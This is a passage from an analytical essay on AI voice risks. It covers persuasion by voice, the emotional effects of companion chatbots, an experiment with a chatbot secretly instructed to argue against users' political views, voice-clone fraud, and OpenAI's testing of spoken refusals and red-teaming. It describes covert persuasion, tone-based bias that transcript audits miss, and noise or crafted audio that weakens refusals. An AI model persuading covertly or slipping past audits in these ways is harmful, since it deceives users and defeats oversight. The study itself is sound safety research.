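However, female voices were less persuasive when used to argue for positions that conflict with stereotypes about women, while male voices had no such penalty. The two findings are compatible, because a penalty on some topics can be too small to show up in the average, or female voices may do slightly better on other topics.

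Someone who wants to persuade people could avoid the penalty by choosing the voice to suit the topic. Suppose, for illustration, that female voices lose 2 points on a quarter of topics. An AI that picks its voice at random would use a female voice half the time, so it would lose 2 × ¼ × ½ = 0.25 points on average. Choosing the right voice for each topic would recover only those 0.25 points. The gain could be larger if different listeners respond to different voices.

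Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, found that such differences exist. They ran five randomised field experiments with 123,946 calls from a chatbot to customers, and varied both what the chatbot said and how it sounded:

- Plain statements worked better than questions or rhetorical questions.
- Gentle and stern tones both worked better than a flirtatious one.
- The apparent age of the voice made no difference overall.
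- The gender of the voice mattered only in combination with its tone.

The effects also varied with the customer's gender, the price of the product, the size or status of the city, and whether the call came on a weekday or a weekend. Jia and colleagues conclude that no single voice is best.

The calls were made to real customers rather than paid study participants, so the results are more relevant to commercial persuasion than those of most laboratory studies. But only the results on tone, age and gender concern the voice, because the advantage of plain statements is about wording and could apply just as well to a text message.

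In experiments this large, a statistically clear effect can still be small. Suppose each of the five experiments compared two groups of about 12,400 calls, and 5% of calls in one group led to a sale. The researchers would then have an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 5.8% in the other group. That increase hardly matters to any one customer, but it would give a company that makes a million calls about 8,000 extra sales.

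When results depend on so many circumstances, some of the patterns may also be due to chance. Before relying on a pattern, a company would have to check that, say, gentle voices still work better on weekend calls about expensive products. This is easy with an AI caller because, unlike a call centre's staff, it can use a new voice for every customer. The company can test hundreds of combinations and use whichever works best. Experiments that assign voices at random don't select the best ones in this way, so they may understate what a determined persuader could achieve.

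Even then, the persuader would be choosing among AI voices. A flirtatious tone worked less well than a gentle one, so voice can harm persuasion as well as help it, and a badly chosen voice might well do worse than text. Findings on gender are inconsistent. Flavián and colleagues found that recommendations in a male voice were more effective, but neither of the two larger studies found this overall.

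### The main experiments compared

| Experiment | Comparison | Sample | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frantzi and colleagues | Spoken AI and no AI conversation | 616 people | Opinion on feminism, 0 to 10 | Shifts of −0.96, +0.38 and −0.37 |
| Choi and colleagues | AI and human callers | Borrowers with late payments | Repayment | AI substantially less effective |
| Moore and colleagues | Speech with transcript, text, and control topics | 24 in audio, 32 in main text group | Belief in a claim, 0 to 100 | Both beat control; too few people to compare them |
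| Albrecht and colleagues | Text, voice, avatar and neutral voice | 92 people | Connection to future self | No significant difference between the first three |
| *Is voice really persuasive?* | Voice and text assistants | 450 people | Brand attitude and purchase intention | Text seemed more human-like, which improved both |
| Voorveld and colleagues | Voice and text assistants | 212 people | Brand attitude | Voice with adapted intonation beat text |
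| Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn | Talking avatars, text chatbot and no conversation | 576 people | Product choice, 0 to 4, and attitudes | Unnamed avatar beat text by 0.40 on choice, but not clearly on attitudes |
| *The Sound of Persuasion* | Male and female AI voices | 4,300 people | Political opinions | No overall difference; penalty for female voices on some positions |
| Jia and colleagues | AI voices and phrasings | 123,946 calls | Customers' response to the call | No single best voice; flirtatious tone did worse |

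## What risks does a test of one conversation leave out?

OpenAI's 2024 test measured how far one clip or one conversation moved a listener's party preference. Outside the test, someone might talk to the same voice every day for months, or mistake a voice on the phone for a relative's. A persuader can also use AI to call a million people. A test of a single conversation can miss harm in all of these cases. It can also exaggerate the danger, because researchers pay participants to have conversations that most people would never start.

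### Four weeks of typing or talking

The four-week trial of emotional support mentioned earlier, which OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab, is the best evidence on repeated spoken contact. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. They also varied whether people discussed personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked.

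The researchers measured loneliness, social interaction with real people, problematic use of the chatbot, and emotional dependence on it. They didn't measure opinions. But someone who relies on a voice for comfort will probably keep listening to it, and may be slower to doubt what it says.

A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang et al., 2025), reports that for a given amount of use, people with either voice were less lonely and less emotionally reliant than people who typed, and had less problematic use. These advantages shrank with heavy use, especially for the neutral voice. People who spent longer with the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than people who typed.

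*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, the revised version of the trial's main paper, reports no significant effect of text, voice or conversation topic on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whether they typed or talked.

The two results can both be true, because the first one adjusts for how long people used the chatbot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that talking instead of typing lowers a loneliness score by 0.10 points for any given amount of use. Suppose also that people who talk use the chatbot five minutes longer each day, and that each extra minute adds 0.02 points. The total effect of voice is

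−0.10 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.

Adjusting for how long people talk would show a 0.10-point benefit from voice, even though people given a voice chatbot would end up exactly as lonely as people given a text one. The unadjusted comparison is more useful for judging a product, because a company can't hold constant how long its users talk.

Heavy use was linked to worse outcomes, but it may not have caused them. The researchers assigned the format but not the number of minutes, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot more.

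The trial found no significant effect of voice, but it could easily have missed one smaller than about 0.22 standard deviations. With about 327 people in each format, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly that size, or a slightly smaller one if the researchers adjusted for people's initial answers. The researchers also didn't measure emotional reliance until the end of the first week, so they would have missed any reliance that formed in the first few days and then stayed level.

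Phang and colleagues found that among people who began with high emotional reliance and problematic use, both fell significantly more with the engaging voice than with text. This is weak evidence because it comes from a subgroup in a trial that found no overall effect, but it doesn't support the usual worry that a warm, expressive voice keeps the most attached people dependent.

### What daily conversations do to attachment

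Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether daily use is better or worse than no use. *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) made that comparison by asking half of a group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The conversations made people lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, and people in the AI group ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the experiment had 12,365 participants and that the AI group typed their conversations.

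Longer-term observational evidence is more mixed. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. Greater use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but the researchers found no such pattern with a broader measure of social connection.

Attachment can grow even while people enjoy the conversations less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,028 people in the UK talked with a text model every weekday for four weeks. Each person used one version of the model, whose internal workings had been adjusted to make it warmer or colder. People rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale in the first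 session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet people's sadness at the end of their conversations rose by about 1.9 points a week, and rose faster with the warmer models. Four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health.

A company that tested these models in a single session would have overestimated how much people like a warm model in the long run and seen little of the attachment. The same could be true of an expressive voice, but Kirk and colleagues didn't test one.

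The topic of conversation affected people's reliance on the AI more than the AI's warmth did. Discussing emotional topics instead of politics raised reliance by 8.6 points, while the warmer models raised it by 2.7. Topic also mattered in the OpenAI and MIT trial. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that the trial's participants came to prefer AI to humans for discussing personal issues only if their daily conversations were personal. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi and Fang, 2026) reports this change as an 11.6% rise in the preference for AI support and a 10.3% fall in the preference for human support.

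Voice might therefore increase reliance indirectly, by changing what people talk about. In *Future You*, people who spoke to an AI turned more to personal reflection than people who typed. But this is a guess that combines two separate findings. The OpenAI and MIT trial could have detected a large effect of this kind and found none.

In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), people felt closer to an AI and told it more about themselves over successive sessions, though the study can't show whether one caused the other. A persuader could use these disclosures to choose arguments, and a test in which the person and the AI have just met can't measure that advantage.

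### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

It seems natural to assume that the small effect one conversation has on someone's views will add up to a large effect over fifty. The best test of this assumption used a chatbot that people mostly saw as an ordinary assistant.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a chatbot they had built. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot was secretly instructed to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups kept using the unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of those two groups had a single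 conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the passages that named the policy | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |

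One overt conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion, mainly because the covert chatbot rarely got a chance to argue about the policy. Velez and colleagues chose a topic that touches on jobs, money and the economy, and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, but after five weeks only a third of the covert group had seen the policy mentioned. The researchers then added suggested conversation topics and an economics news story to the platform, but 40% of the group still never encountered the policy.

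Lack of opportunity was only part of the reason. For the people who received an argument because of the experiment, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. A passing remark in a conversation about something else is apparently much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

The researchers found no sign that influence accumulated, either over the weeks or as people heard more arguments. Weekly surveys showed no detectable effect in any week and no clear growth. The third of people whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for persuasion had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but they were not detectably more persuaded.

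A rough calculation shows how far the result falls short of simple accumulation. People in the covert group had about two conversations each that mentioned the policy. If every word were as persuasive as a word in the overt conversation, and the effects added up, their opinions should have moved by

2 × (54 ÷ 212) × 0.36 ≈ 0.18 standard deviations,

or about five times as far as they did.

A weaker accumulation could still exist. If the tiny covert effect grew in proportion to the number of persuasive conversations, the third of participants who had the most would have moved only about 0.03 standard deviations further than the third who had the fewest. The experiment was too small to detect that difference.

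Fading offers a better way to think about repetition. Suppose each conversation moves opinion by *e*, and a share *r* of any change remains by the time of the next one. The total then approaches a ceiling:

e + er + er² + … = e ÷ (1 − r).

If 10% of a conversation's effect remains when the next one starts, the combined effect of repeated conversations can reach at most about 1.1 times the effect of one, compared with ten times if 90% remains. The combined effect therefore depends heavily on how often people talk about the subject.

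Another part of the same study gives a rough value for *r*. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues asked participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented a favourable view to some and a balanced view to others. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later, so *r* is about 0.6. If people had an equally effective conversation every three weeks, the effect would level off at 0.168 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 0.42 standard deviations, two and a half times the effect of one conversation. In practice the limit would probably be lower, since the AI would soon run out of new arguments.

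So repetition could matter a lot to someone who chooses to discuss politics with an AI every evening, but such people seem to be rare. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for late September 2026, shortly before the US midterms, when only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting.

The experiment also shows that covert persuasion has a commercial drawback. People in the covert group were more likely than the control group to feel that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them. Their willingness to recommend it and their willingness to keep using it were each 0.11 standard deviations lower.

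### Could a voice succeed where covert text failed?

The chatbot in this experiment had a hands-free voice mode, but Velez and colleagues didn't compare voice with text. Voice could change both how often an AI has a chance to persuade someone and how persuasive it is.

Spoken conversations may wander more than typed ones, as the student debates in Jain and Wang's study did. A rambling spoken chat about a bad day at work might give a chatbot more chances to mention basic income than a typed request for a spreadsheet formula would.

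A spoken remark is also harder to skip than a written one, and a 54-word aside takes about 22 seconds to say. This could make the aside more persuasive, but it would also be more noticeable, and people already noticed the restrained version in text.

The bigger difference may be that a voice model can favor one side through tone alone. Velez and colleagues argue that outsiders could detect covert persuasion because it has to appear in what a chatbot says. An auditor could ask the same questions every week and compare the answers. This works for text, but a voice model might describe two policies in balanced words while sounding confident about one and doubtful about the other, and a transcript would not show the difference. Van Zant and Berger found that a persuasive tone made people like a product more even when the speaker read from a fixed script, so this is plausible.

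Nobody seems to have tested whether tone alone can shift political opinions over weeks. Tone had only a small effect on product ratings, even after a recording entirely about the product, and that effect could easily fade before the AI had another chance to reinforce it. An auditor could also detect a biased tone by analysing the audio. But anyone who cites the text experiment as evidence that covert persuasion is weak and easy to detect should be less sure that it is easy to detect when the AI speaks.

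### When the voice belongs to someone else

Voice cloning software uses a recording of a person to produce new speech in that person's voice. A clone can change what people do without persuading them of anything in the usual sense. Suppose a father sends money after hearing a clone of his daughter's voice ask for help. He was already willing to help her, so the caller only had to deceive him about who was asking, not change his opinion with an argument. A survey of party preferences before and after a conversation can't measure this kind of influence.

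In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a call in a fake version of President Biden's voice, telling them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that the political consultant behind the call was fined $6 million and the company that transmitted it $1 million. The message was a recording of about 40 seconds. It didn't need a conversation or much of an argument, because it relied on the president's authority.

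In rare cases, GPT-4o accidentally imitated its user's voice, which showed that the model could copy a voice from the conversation alone. OpenAI limits the model to preset voices and relies on the classifier described earlier, which checks the audio while the model is speaking.

In tests on English conversations, the classifier had a precision of 0.96, so about one in 25 of its alarms was false. In other languages the precision was 0.95, and OpenAI warned that the system might end more conversations than necessary. These rates depend on the share of test samples that contained a wrong voice, so they don't measure how often the classifier interrupts ordinary users.

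The classifier makes it hard to impersonate someone with ChatGPT, but it doesn't affect other software. Barrington and colleagues note that a commercial cloning service cost as little as $5 a month. For GPT-Live-1, OpenAI gives custom voices only to eligible developers who request them. Restrictions like these keep OpenAI's own voice models from adding much to the risk of impersonation, but they can't reduce the risk that already exists.

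### Can people recognise a cloned voice?

In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) played pairs of recordings to 1,290 listeners and asked whether both came from the same person. The speakers were 100 public figures, and some of the recordings were voice clones.

| Pair of recordings | Listeners who heard the same person |
|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one speaker | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that speaker | 59% |
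| Real recordings of two different speakers | 26% |

Listeners thought two genuine recordings of one speaker came from different people almost a third of the time, so even a perfect clone would have scored only 69%. A useless one would have scored about 26%. The clones scored roughly three quarters of the way from useless to perfect, partly because people are bad at this task even when nobody is trying to fool them.

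Someone who answers the phone may be easier to fool than these listeners, who had just heard the real voice and knew they had to compare voices. A caller can give a name before the other person starts to wonder who is speaking, and a poor line can explain why the voice sounds a little odd.

On the other hand, most of the listeners didn't know the speakers. In 78% of the trials, they failed to name the public figure they had just heard. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* points out that people have detailed memories of the voices of friends and partners, so a clone that fools strangers might not fool a parent. There is little evidence on familiar voices, but in an experiment described in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), listeners heard a cloned voice of a professor they knew and correctly recognised it as a clone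 in only 37% of cases.

### How much fraud involves a cloned voice?

The best official figures come from the FBI, which collects reports of online crime in the United States. Its report for 2025 was the first with a section on AI. According to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, 22,364 complaints involved AI, with losses of nearly $893 million, about 4% of all losses reported.

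The FBI doesn't count voice clones separately. Its figure for AI-assisted fraud also covers fake profiles, forged identity documents and fabricated videos. iTnews reports in *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* that investment scams made up $632 million of that figure, which leaves about $261 million for everything else. AARP, an American organisation for older people, lists calls from a supposed relative in distress among the AI scams, and these would mostly fall within the $261 million. Some investment scams may have used cloned voices too, so the total for voice clones could be higher than that.

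The true losses could be higher or lower. Many victims never report a fraud, and someone who still believes they heard their grandson's voice won't mention AI. The FBI says its AI figures may be too low. But other victims may blame AI for a call from a human impostor who was good at sounding upset.

Even if cloned voices accounted for the whole $893 million, the losses would be less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of dollars that OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework required for a catastrophic risk. Voice fraud is a serious crime and probably the clearest case in which speech adds a danger that text lacks, but it would reach that threshold only if it became hundreds of times more common or someone used a clone to trigger a much larger disaster.

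### What would a million calls cost?

At $0.05 a minute for GPT-Live-1's voice layer, a million ten-minute calls cost

1,000,000 × 10 × $0.05 = $500,000.

The phone line, the text model and a list of people to call cost extra.

The voice layer costs $3 an hour, less than half of the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. The larger advantage is speed. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 83 years to make a million ten-minute calls, while an AI could in principle make them in a few days.

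Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of persuading voters with a typed chatbot. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports their estimate as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. These figures include the cost of getting people to engage.

At those prices, $500,000 would persuade about 6,700 to 10,400 people. A million completed calls would therefore match the chatbot's cost per person persuaded if they changed the minds of only 0.7 to 1% of listeners, not counting the other expenses. If the calls were as effective as the overt conversation about basic income, they would persuade 210,000 people at $2.38 each, making them at least 20 times cheaper than any method in Chen and colleagues' comparison.

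The flaw in this calculation is the word "completed". Few people answer calls from unknown numbers, and fewer still will discuss tax policy with a machine for ten minutes. Suppose that 10% of people answer and 5% of those stay for the full ten minutes, while the others hang up after 30 seconds. These percentages are invented, but they show how the result changes:

| Assumptions for a million attempted calls | Full conversations | People persuaded | Total cost | Cost per person persuaded |
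|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone listens for ten minutes, 21% persuaded | 1,000,000 | 210,000 | $500,000 | $2.38 |
| 10% answer, 5% of them stay | 5,000 | 1,050 | $4,875 | $4.64 |
| Same, plus $0.05 per attempted call for other expenses | 5,000 | 1,050 | $54,875 | $52 |
| Same, but only 2% persuaded | 5,000 | 100 | $54,875 | $549 |

People who hang up add little to the cost of the voice layer, because the caller pays by the minute, but they greatly reduce the number of people persuaded. In the third row, the cost per person falls within the published range for typed chatbots, and most of that cost comes from small expenses on each attempted call. Persuading 100,000 people would take about 95 million attempted calls, and at that rate the caller would use up the available phone numbers before the budget.

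The 21% is also a very generous estimate. Researchers measured it immediately after paid participants had a typed conversation about a policy on which few people have firm views. A call about a presidential candidate would probably be much less persuasive.

Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about text. In their experiments, a chatbot persuaded people roughly as well as a video of a human advocate, at a lower estimated cost. However, traditional methods were easier to scale up. A campaign can show an advertisement to millions of people who never asked to see it, but a conversation requires the other person to take part.

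Cheap calls are a bigger worry for fraud than for elections. The average loss in the FBI's AI complaints was about $40,000, which would pay for the voice layer of 80,000 ten-minute calls. A criminal can therefore profit even if almost everyone hangs up, while a political campaign with the same success rate would achieve almost nothing.

Users of a popular voice assistant start the conversations themselves, so it has the audience that a political caller lacks, but it seldom has a reason to bring up politics. If covert persuasion through an assistant used by 10 million voters had the 1-percentage-point effect estimated in the basic income experiment, it would shift 100,000 people, enough to decide a close election. The confidence interval for that estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true shift could be zero or more than three times as large.

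## Does voice add to biological, cyber or autonomy risk?

Speech probably adds little to these risks by itself. A voice can persuade partly by how it sounds, but help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack depends mainly on the model's knowledge and abilities, which speech doesn't increase. Voice could still make dangerous help easier to use, or make a model's refusals less reliable. These possibilities mattered little in 2024, because GPT-4o wasn't capable enough to be very dangerous in any modality, but they matter more now that people can talk to systems that draw on far stronger text models.

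### What OpenAI tested in 2024

When OpenAI concluded that GPT-4o's voice didn't meaningfully increase preparedness risk, it had tested only persuasion in speech. For the other three categories, OpenAI tested what GPT-4o could do in text, and rated the risk low:

| Risk | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 172 hacking-competition tasks, ten attempts at each | Solved 19% of high-school tasks, 0% of college tasks and 1% of professional tasks |
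| Biology | Questions about practical know-how and troubleshooting | 69% correct, taking the consensus of ten answers |
| Autonomy | Tasks needed for copying itself and acquiring resources | 0% over 100 trials |
| Autonomy | Machine-learning engineering tasks | 0 of 10 trials |
| Autonomy | SWE-Bench, which tests the repair of real software | 19% |

In the hacking tasks, GPT-4o had to find text hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. It could use standard hacking tools and had up to 30 rounds per attempt. It often started with a sensible strategy but failed to switch to another when the first one failed.

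OpenAI also ran a randomised trial in which experts and novices answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, with help from the internet, GPT-4o, or a version of GPT-4o trained to answer risky questions directly. Including that version was sensible because it separates the model's knowledge from its refusals.

Two outside organisations tested GPT-4o after OpenAI released a version that could produce only text. METR, which measures what AI agents can do, gave the model 86 tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity, and found no significant increase in ability over GPT-4. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, used 14 tasks to test how well GPT-4o could reason about itself and about others. The model was good at answering questions about what other people believe, but weak when it had to act on such reasoning. Apollo thought it unlikely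 that GPT-4o could scheme against its developers with catastrophic results.

### Can text tests stand in for speech?

OpenAI therefore largely inferred its conclusion about voice from text. That is reasonable for knowledge, because GPT-4o handles text and audio in the same neural network. If speaking changes such a model's abilities, it is more likely to weaken them than to improve them.

OpenAI asked GPT-4o some exam questions aloud, including questions on virology and computer security, to test whether the model served people with different accents equally well. OpenAI compared results between voices, but not with results from typed questions. GPT-4o did marginally worse with 27 varied human voices than with three of OpenAI's own synthetic voices, but the difference wasn't significant.

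OpenAI was more careful about medicine. It ran 22 text-based tests of GPT-4o's clinical knowledge, then called for further work on whether the results also held in audio. The difference makes some sense. If a model performs worse in audio than in text, a text test will overstate its usefulness both to a doctor and to someone building a weapon. In a safety assessment, overstating its usefulness for building weapons errs on the side of caution.

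OpenAI could infer from text tests that GPT-4o didn't have dangerous knowledge in voice mode, but it had to test spoken refusals separately. If a model refuses harmful requests less reliably aloud than in writing, a text test will make it look safer than it is.

Speech is also a slow way to deliver technical material. A short line of code such as `for i in range(10):` becomes ten spoken words ("for i in range, open bracket, ten, close bracket, colon"), which take 4 seconds at a normal pace. At that rate, a model would take 33 minutes to read out a 500-line program, and the listener would have to type it without a mistake.

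A laboratory procedure is easier to say aloud, but one of 3,000 words takes 20 minutes to speak, and mishearing "fifteen" as "fifty" might ruin the result. An app can avoid both problems by showing the words on screen, but then the person is reading and the voice adds almost nothing.

This argument is much weaker for AI agents, which can write and run the code themselves once the user tells them what to do. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the company's threshold for critical cyber risk, which a model can reach by devising and carrying out new attack strategies against hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". An attacker could type such a goal in one sentence, so speaking it would save only a few seconds.

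Speech gives a model some abilities that text can't, such as recognising people by their voices, which could help with surveillance. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests to identify people this way, and the share it handled safely rose from 83% in an early version to 98% in the released one. But recognising voices wasn't among the dangers that OpenAI's framework tracked.

Voice could also add to cyber risk by letting a model talk to people other than the user. An attacker can get into a company's network by phoning its help desk, posing as an employee and asking for a new password. Hacking competitions in which a model has to find hidden text don't measure this skill, so the text-based tests may have slightly understated the cyber risk from a voice model. The error was probably small for GPT-4o, which was less persuasive than people in OpenAI's voice test. It could be larger for a newer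 model that works over the phone.

### Help for people with their hands full

The best argument that voice adds biological risk is that it could help a novice during laboratory work. Someone wearing gloves can't easily type, but with a voice model they could describe what they see, ask what went wrong and hear the next step without stopping. Written instructions also leave out a lot of practical know-how, which a quick exchange at the right moment might convey better than a long answer read beforehand.

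OpenAI's 2024 tests couldn't have detected this benefit. Participants in the biology trial answered questions and didn't carry out a procedure, so the trial didn't test practical help in either speech or text.

Voice probably adds only a modest benefit, because people can get hands-free help in other ways. They can dictate a question to a phone and have it read the answer aloud, or build a cascaded system by adding speech recognition and synthesis to any text model. A speech-to-speech model mainly adds speed and convenience. If a novice asked 60 questions during a procedure, and each would otherwise take two minutes of removing gloves and typing, voice would save two hours. That would help, but it would rarely determine whether the novice succeeded unless the steps had to follow one another quickly.

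For many practical problems, a model that can see would be more useful than one that can only listen. A novice may not know which details to describe, but a camera would show them. GPT-Live didn't support video when it launched in July 2026. The technology site Thurrott (2026) reports that people who wanted video or screen sharing had to use the previous voice mode. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes that mode as based on a model from the GPT-4o era. At launch, users therefore had to choose between a voice mode with video and one that could draw on OpenAI's best text models.

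Hands-free help may also be most useful in places where safeguards are less reliable. Workshops and laboratories with running equipment are noisy, and OpenAI saw signs that GPT-4o's safety behaviour got worse with background noise.

### Do refusals carry over from text to speech?

OpenAI reused its text tests to check GPT-4o's refusals in speech. It converted each written request to audio with Voice Engine, its speech synthesiser, and played the audio to GPT-4o. It then scored a transcript of the spoken answer with the same classifier it used for text. Because the requests were the same in both modalities, this was a better comparison than the one OpenAI made for persuasion.

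As mentioned earlier, OpenAI published two sets of results. It doesn't explain why they differ:

| Measure | Where published | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses | Main part of the PDF | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Safe responses | Appendix and web page | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Harmless requests not refused | Main part of the PDF | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Harmless requests not refused | Appendix and web page | 0.89 | 0.91 |

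In both sets, GPT-4o was about as safe in audio as in text, and it did not refuse harmless requests more often. The harmless requests matter because a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score.

Similar averages don't quite prove that voice adds no way around the safeguards, because a person whose typed request fails can try saying it. The important number is the share of requests that get a safe response in text but an unsafe one in audio. With the lower scores, 5% of responses were unsafe in text and 7% in audio, so that share is between 2%, if every request with an unsafe response in text also got one in audio, and 7%, if none did. OpenAI could calculate the exact share from its data but didn't publish it. With the higher scores, the share would be close to zero, since almost no audio response was unsafe.

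The larger problem is that the test recordings were clean and synthetic. OpenAI notes that real users vary in intonation and emotion, and that other people may be talking in the background. It found no difference in GPT-4o's refusals across a range of accents, but accent is only one of the ways real speech differs from the recordings.

OpenAI also left out or rewrote text that is awkward to say aloud, such as equations and code, because it didn't expect people to speak such things to ChatGPT. That expectation is probably right for ordinary users, but a request for help with hacking could easily contain code, so the spoken tests may have covered hacking less well than the written ones.

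OpenAI does not report how often noise or interruptions made GPT-4o answer requests it would normally refuse, and it lists the problem among those for which safeguards were still at an early stage. People often talk over an assistant without malicious intent. Researchers have also shown that attackers can craft audio that makes some speech models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse.

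The moderation system described earlier gave some extra protection, because an angry or pleading tone couldn't influence it. But it depended on an accurate transcript, and noise that confuses the voice model could also cause transcription errors.

If GPT-4o had refused harmful requests slightly less reliably in voice mode, this would have added little catastrophic risk, because OpenAI rated the model low for biological, cyber and autonomy risk even without its safeguards. Failed refusals could have exposed people to offensive or illegal content, but they could not have given people help that the model was unable to provide.

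### How does GPT-Live compare with older voice models?

By July 2026, OpenAI had built tests specifically for voice. Its safety report on GPT-Live compares the larger model, GPT-Live-1, with the models behind the previous voice mode. OpenAI used recordings from users who had agreed to share them, and artificial requests that it wrote from its safety policies and converted into speech. A higher score means a larger share of acceptable responses:

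| Category | Real requests: old voice | Real requests: GPT-Live-1 | Artificial requests: old voice | Artificial requests: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
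| Hate | Not reported | Not reported | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | Not reported | Not reported | 0.61 | 0.97 |

Illicit behaviour is the closest of these categories to preparedness risk. GPT-Live-1 improved on it, with the share of poor responses to real requests falling from 26% to 3%. The score for GPT-Live-1 mini, the smaller model that serves free users, rose from 0.60 to 0.94.

However, the comparison favours the new models because OpenAI built the test on real requests around cases that the old ones weren't yet handling ideally. Suppose an old model and a new one are equally safe, and each fails on its own 10% of requests. If a fifth of the requests in a test are known failures of the old model, it passes none of these and 90% of the rest, for a score of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while the new model scores about 0.90.

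Some of the improvement is surely real, because requests that one model fails on tend to be hard for similar models too, and GPT-Live-1 handled nearly all of them. It improved just as clearly on the artificial requests, which OpenAI chose by looking for weak areas instead of collecting the old model's individual mistakes.

The same bias should have favoured GPT-Live-1 on emotional reliance, so the fall in the score from 0.88 to 0.82 is a little more worrying than it looks. OpenAI notes that the fall isn't statistically significant. If it treated the two models' responses as independent samples of equal size, that means the category contained fewer than about 270 requests. With 200 requests, the 95% confidence interval would run from a fall of 13 points to a rise of 1 point, so a substantial decline remains possible.

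GPT-Live-1's score on emotional reliance improved from 0.72 to 0.91 in the artificial test. But OpenAI says the real requests more often include long histories and persistent attempts to steer the model, and that failures on them can be subtler. The real requests are probably the better guide, because reliance builds up over many conversations. Even a clear decline in this score would concern users' wellbeing rather than the severe harms that preparedness covers.

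OpenAI reports no separate voice score for biological or cyber risk, and it compares GPT-Live only with other voice systems. So GPT-Live-1 could be much safer than the old voice mode and still refuse fewer harmful requests than GPT-5.5 does when people type them. Measuring the marginal risk of voice would require making the same requests by voice and in text, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o.

It is also unclear how much the test on real requests measures the model's response to spoken audio. OpenAI writes that it transcribed the recordings and then generated the model's responses. If GPT-Live received only the transcripts, hesitation, background noise and tone of voice could not have affected the result. The artificial requests did reach the model as audio, but in a synthetic voice.

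OpenAI's red teamers partly addressed this problem by testing GPT-Live with distorted audio. They also tested it with scams, manipulation, impersonation and voices that sounded like children's. They worked without the released product's monitoring, so they were testing the model's own training. After two further rounds of testing, OpenAI concluded that its fixes were robust. It published no success rates for these attacks, so outsiders can't tell whether noise still makes refusals less reliable, or by how much.

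The old voice mode's scores still mattered after the launch because people needed it for video. Someone who wanted an AI to watch them work would have used the system that scored 0.74 on illicit behaviour. That system had less knowledge than GPT-5.5, which limited the danger, but a safer new voice mode doesn't protect people who still use the old one.

### Why did OpenAI judge GPT-Live to be below the high level?

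The Safety Advisory Group's judgement that GPT-Live couldn't plausibly reach the high level without delegation covered biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. (Persuasion was no longer one of the categories.) OpenAI gave a different reason for each area:

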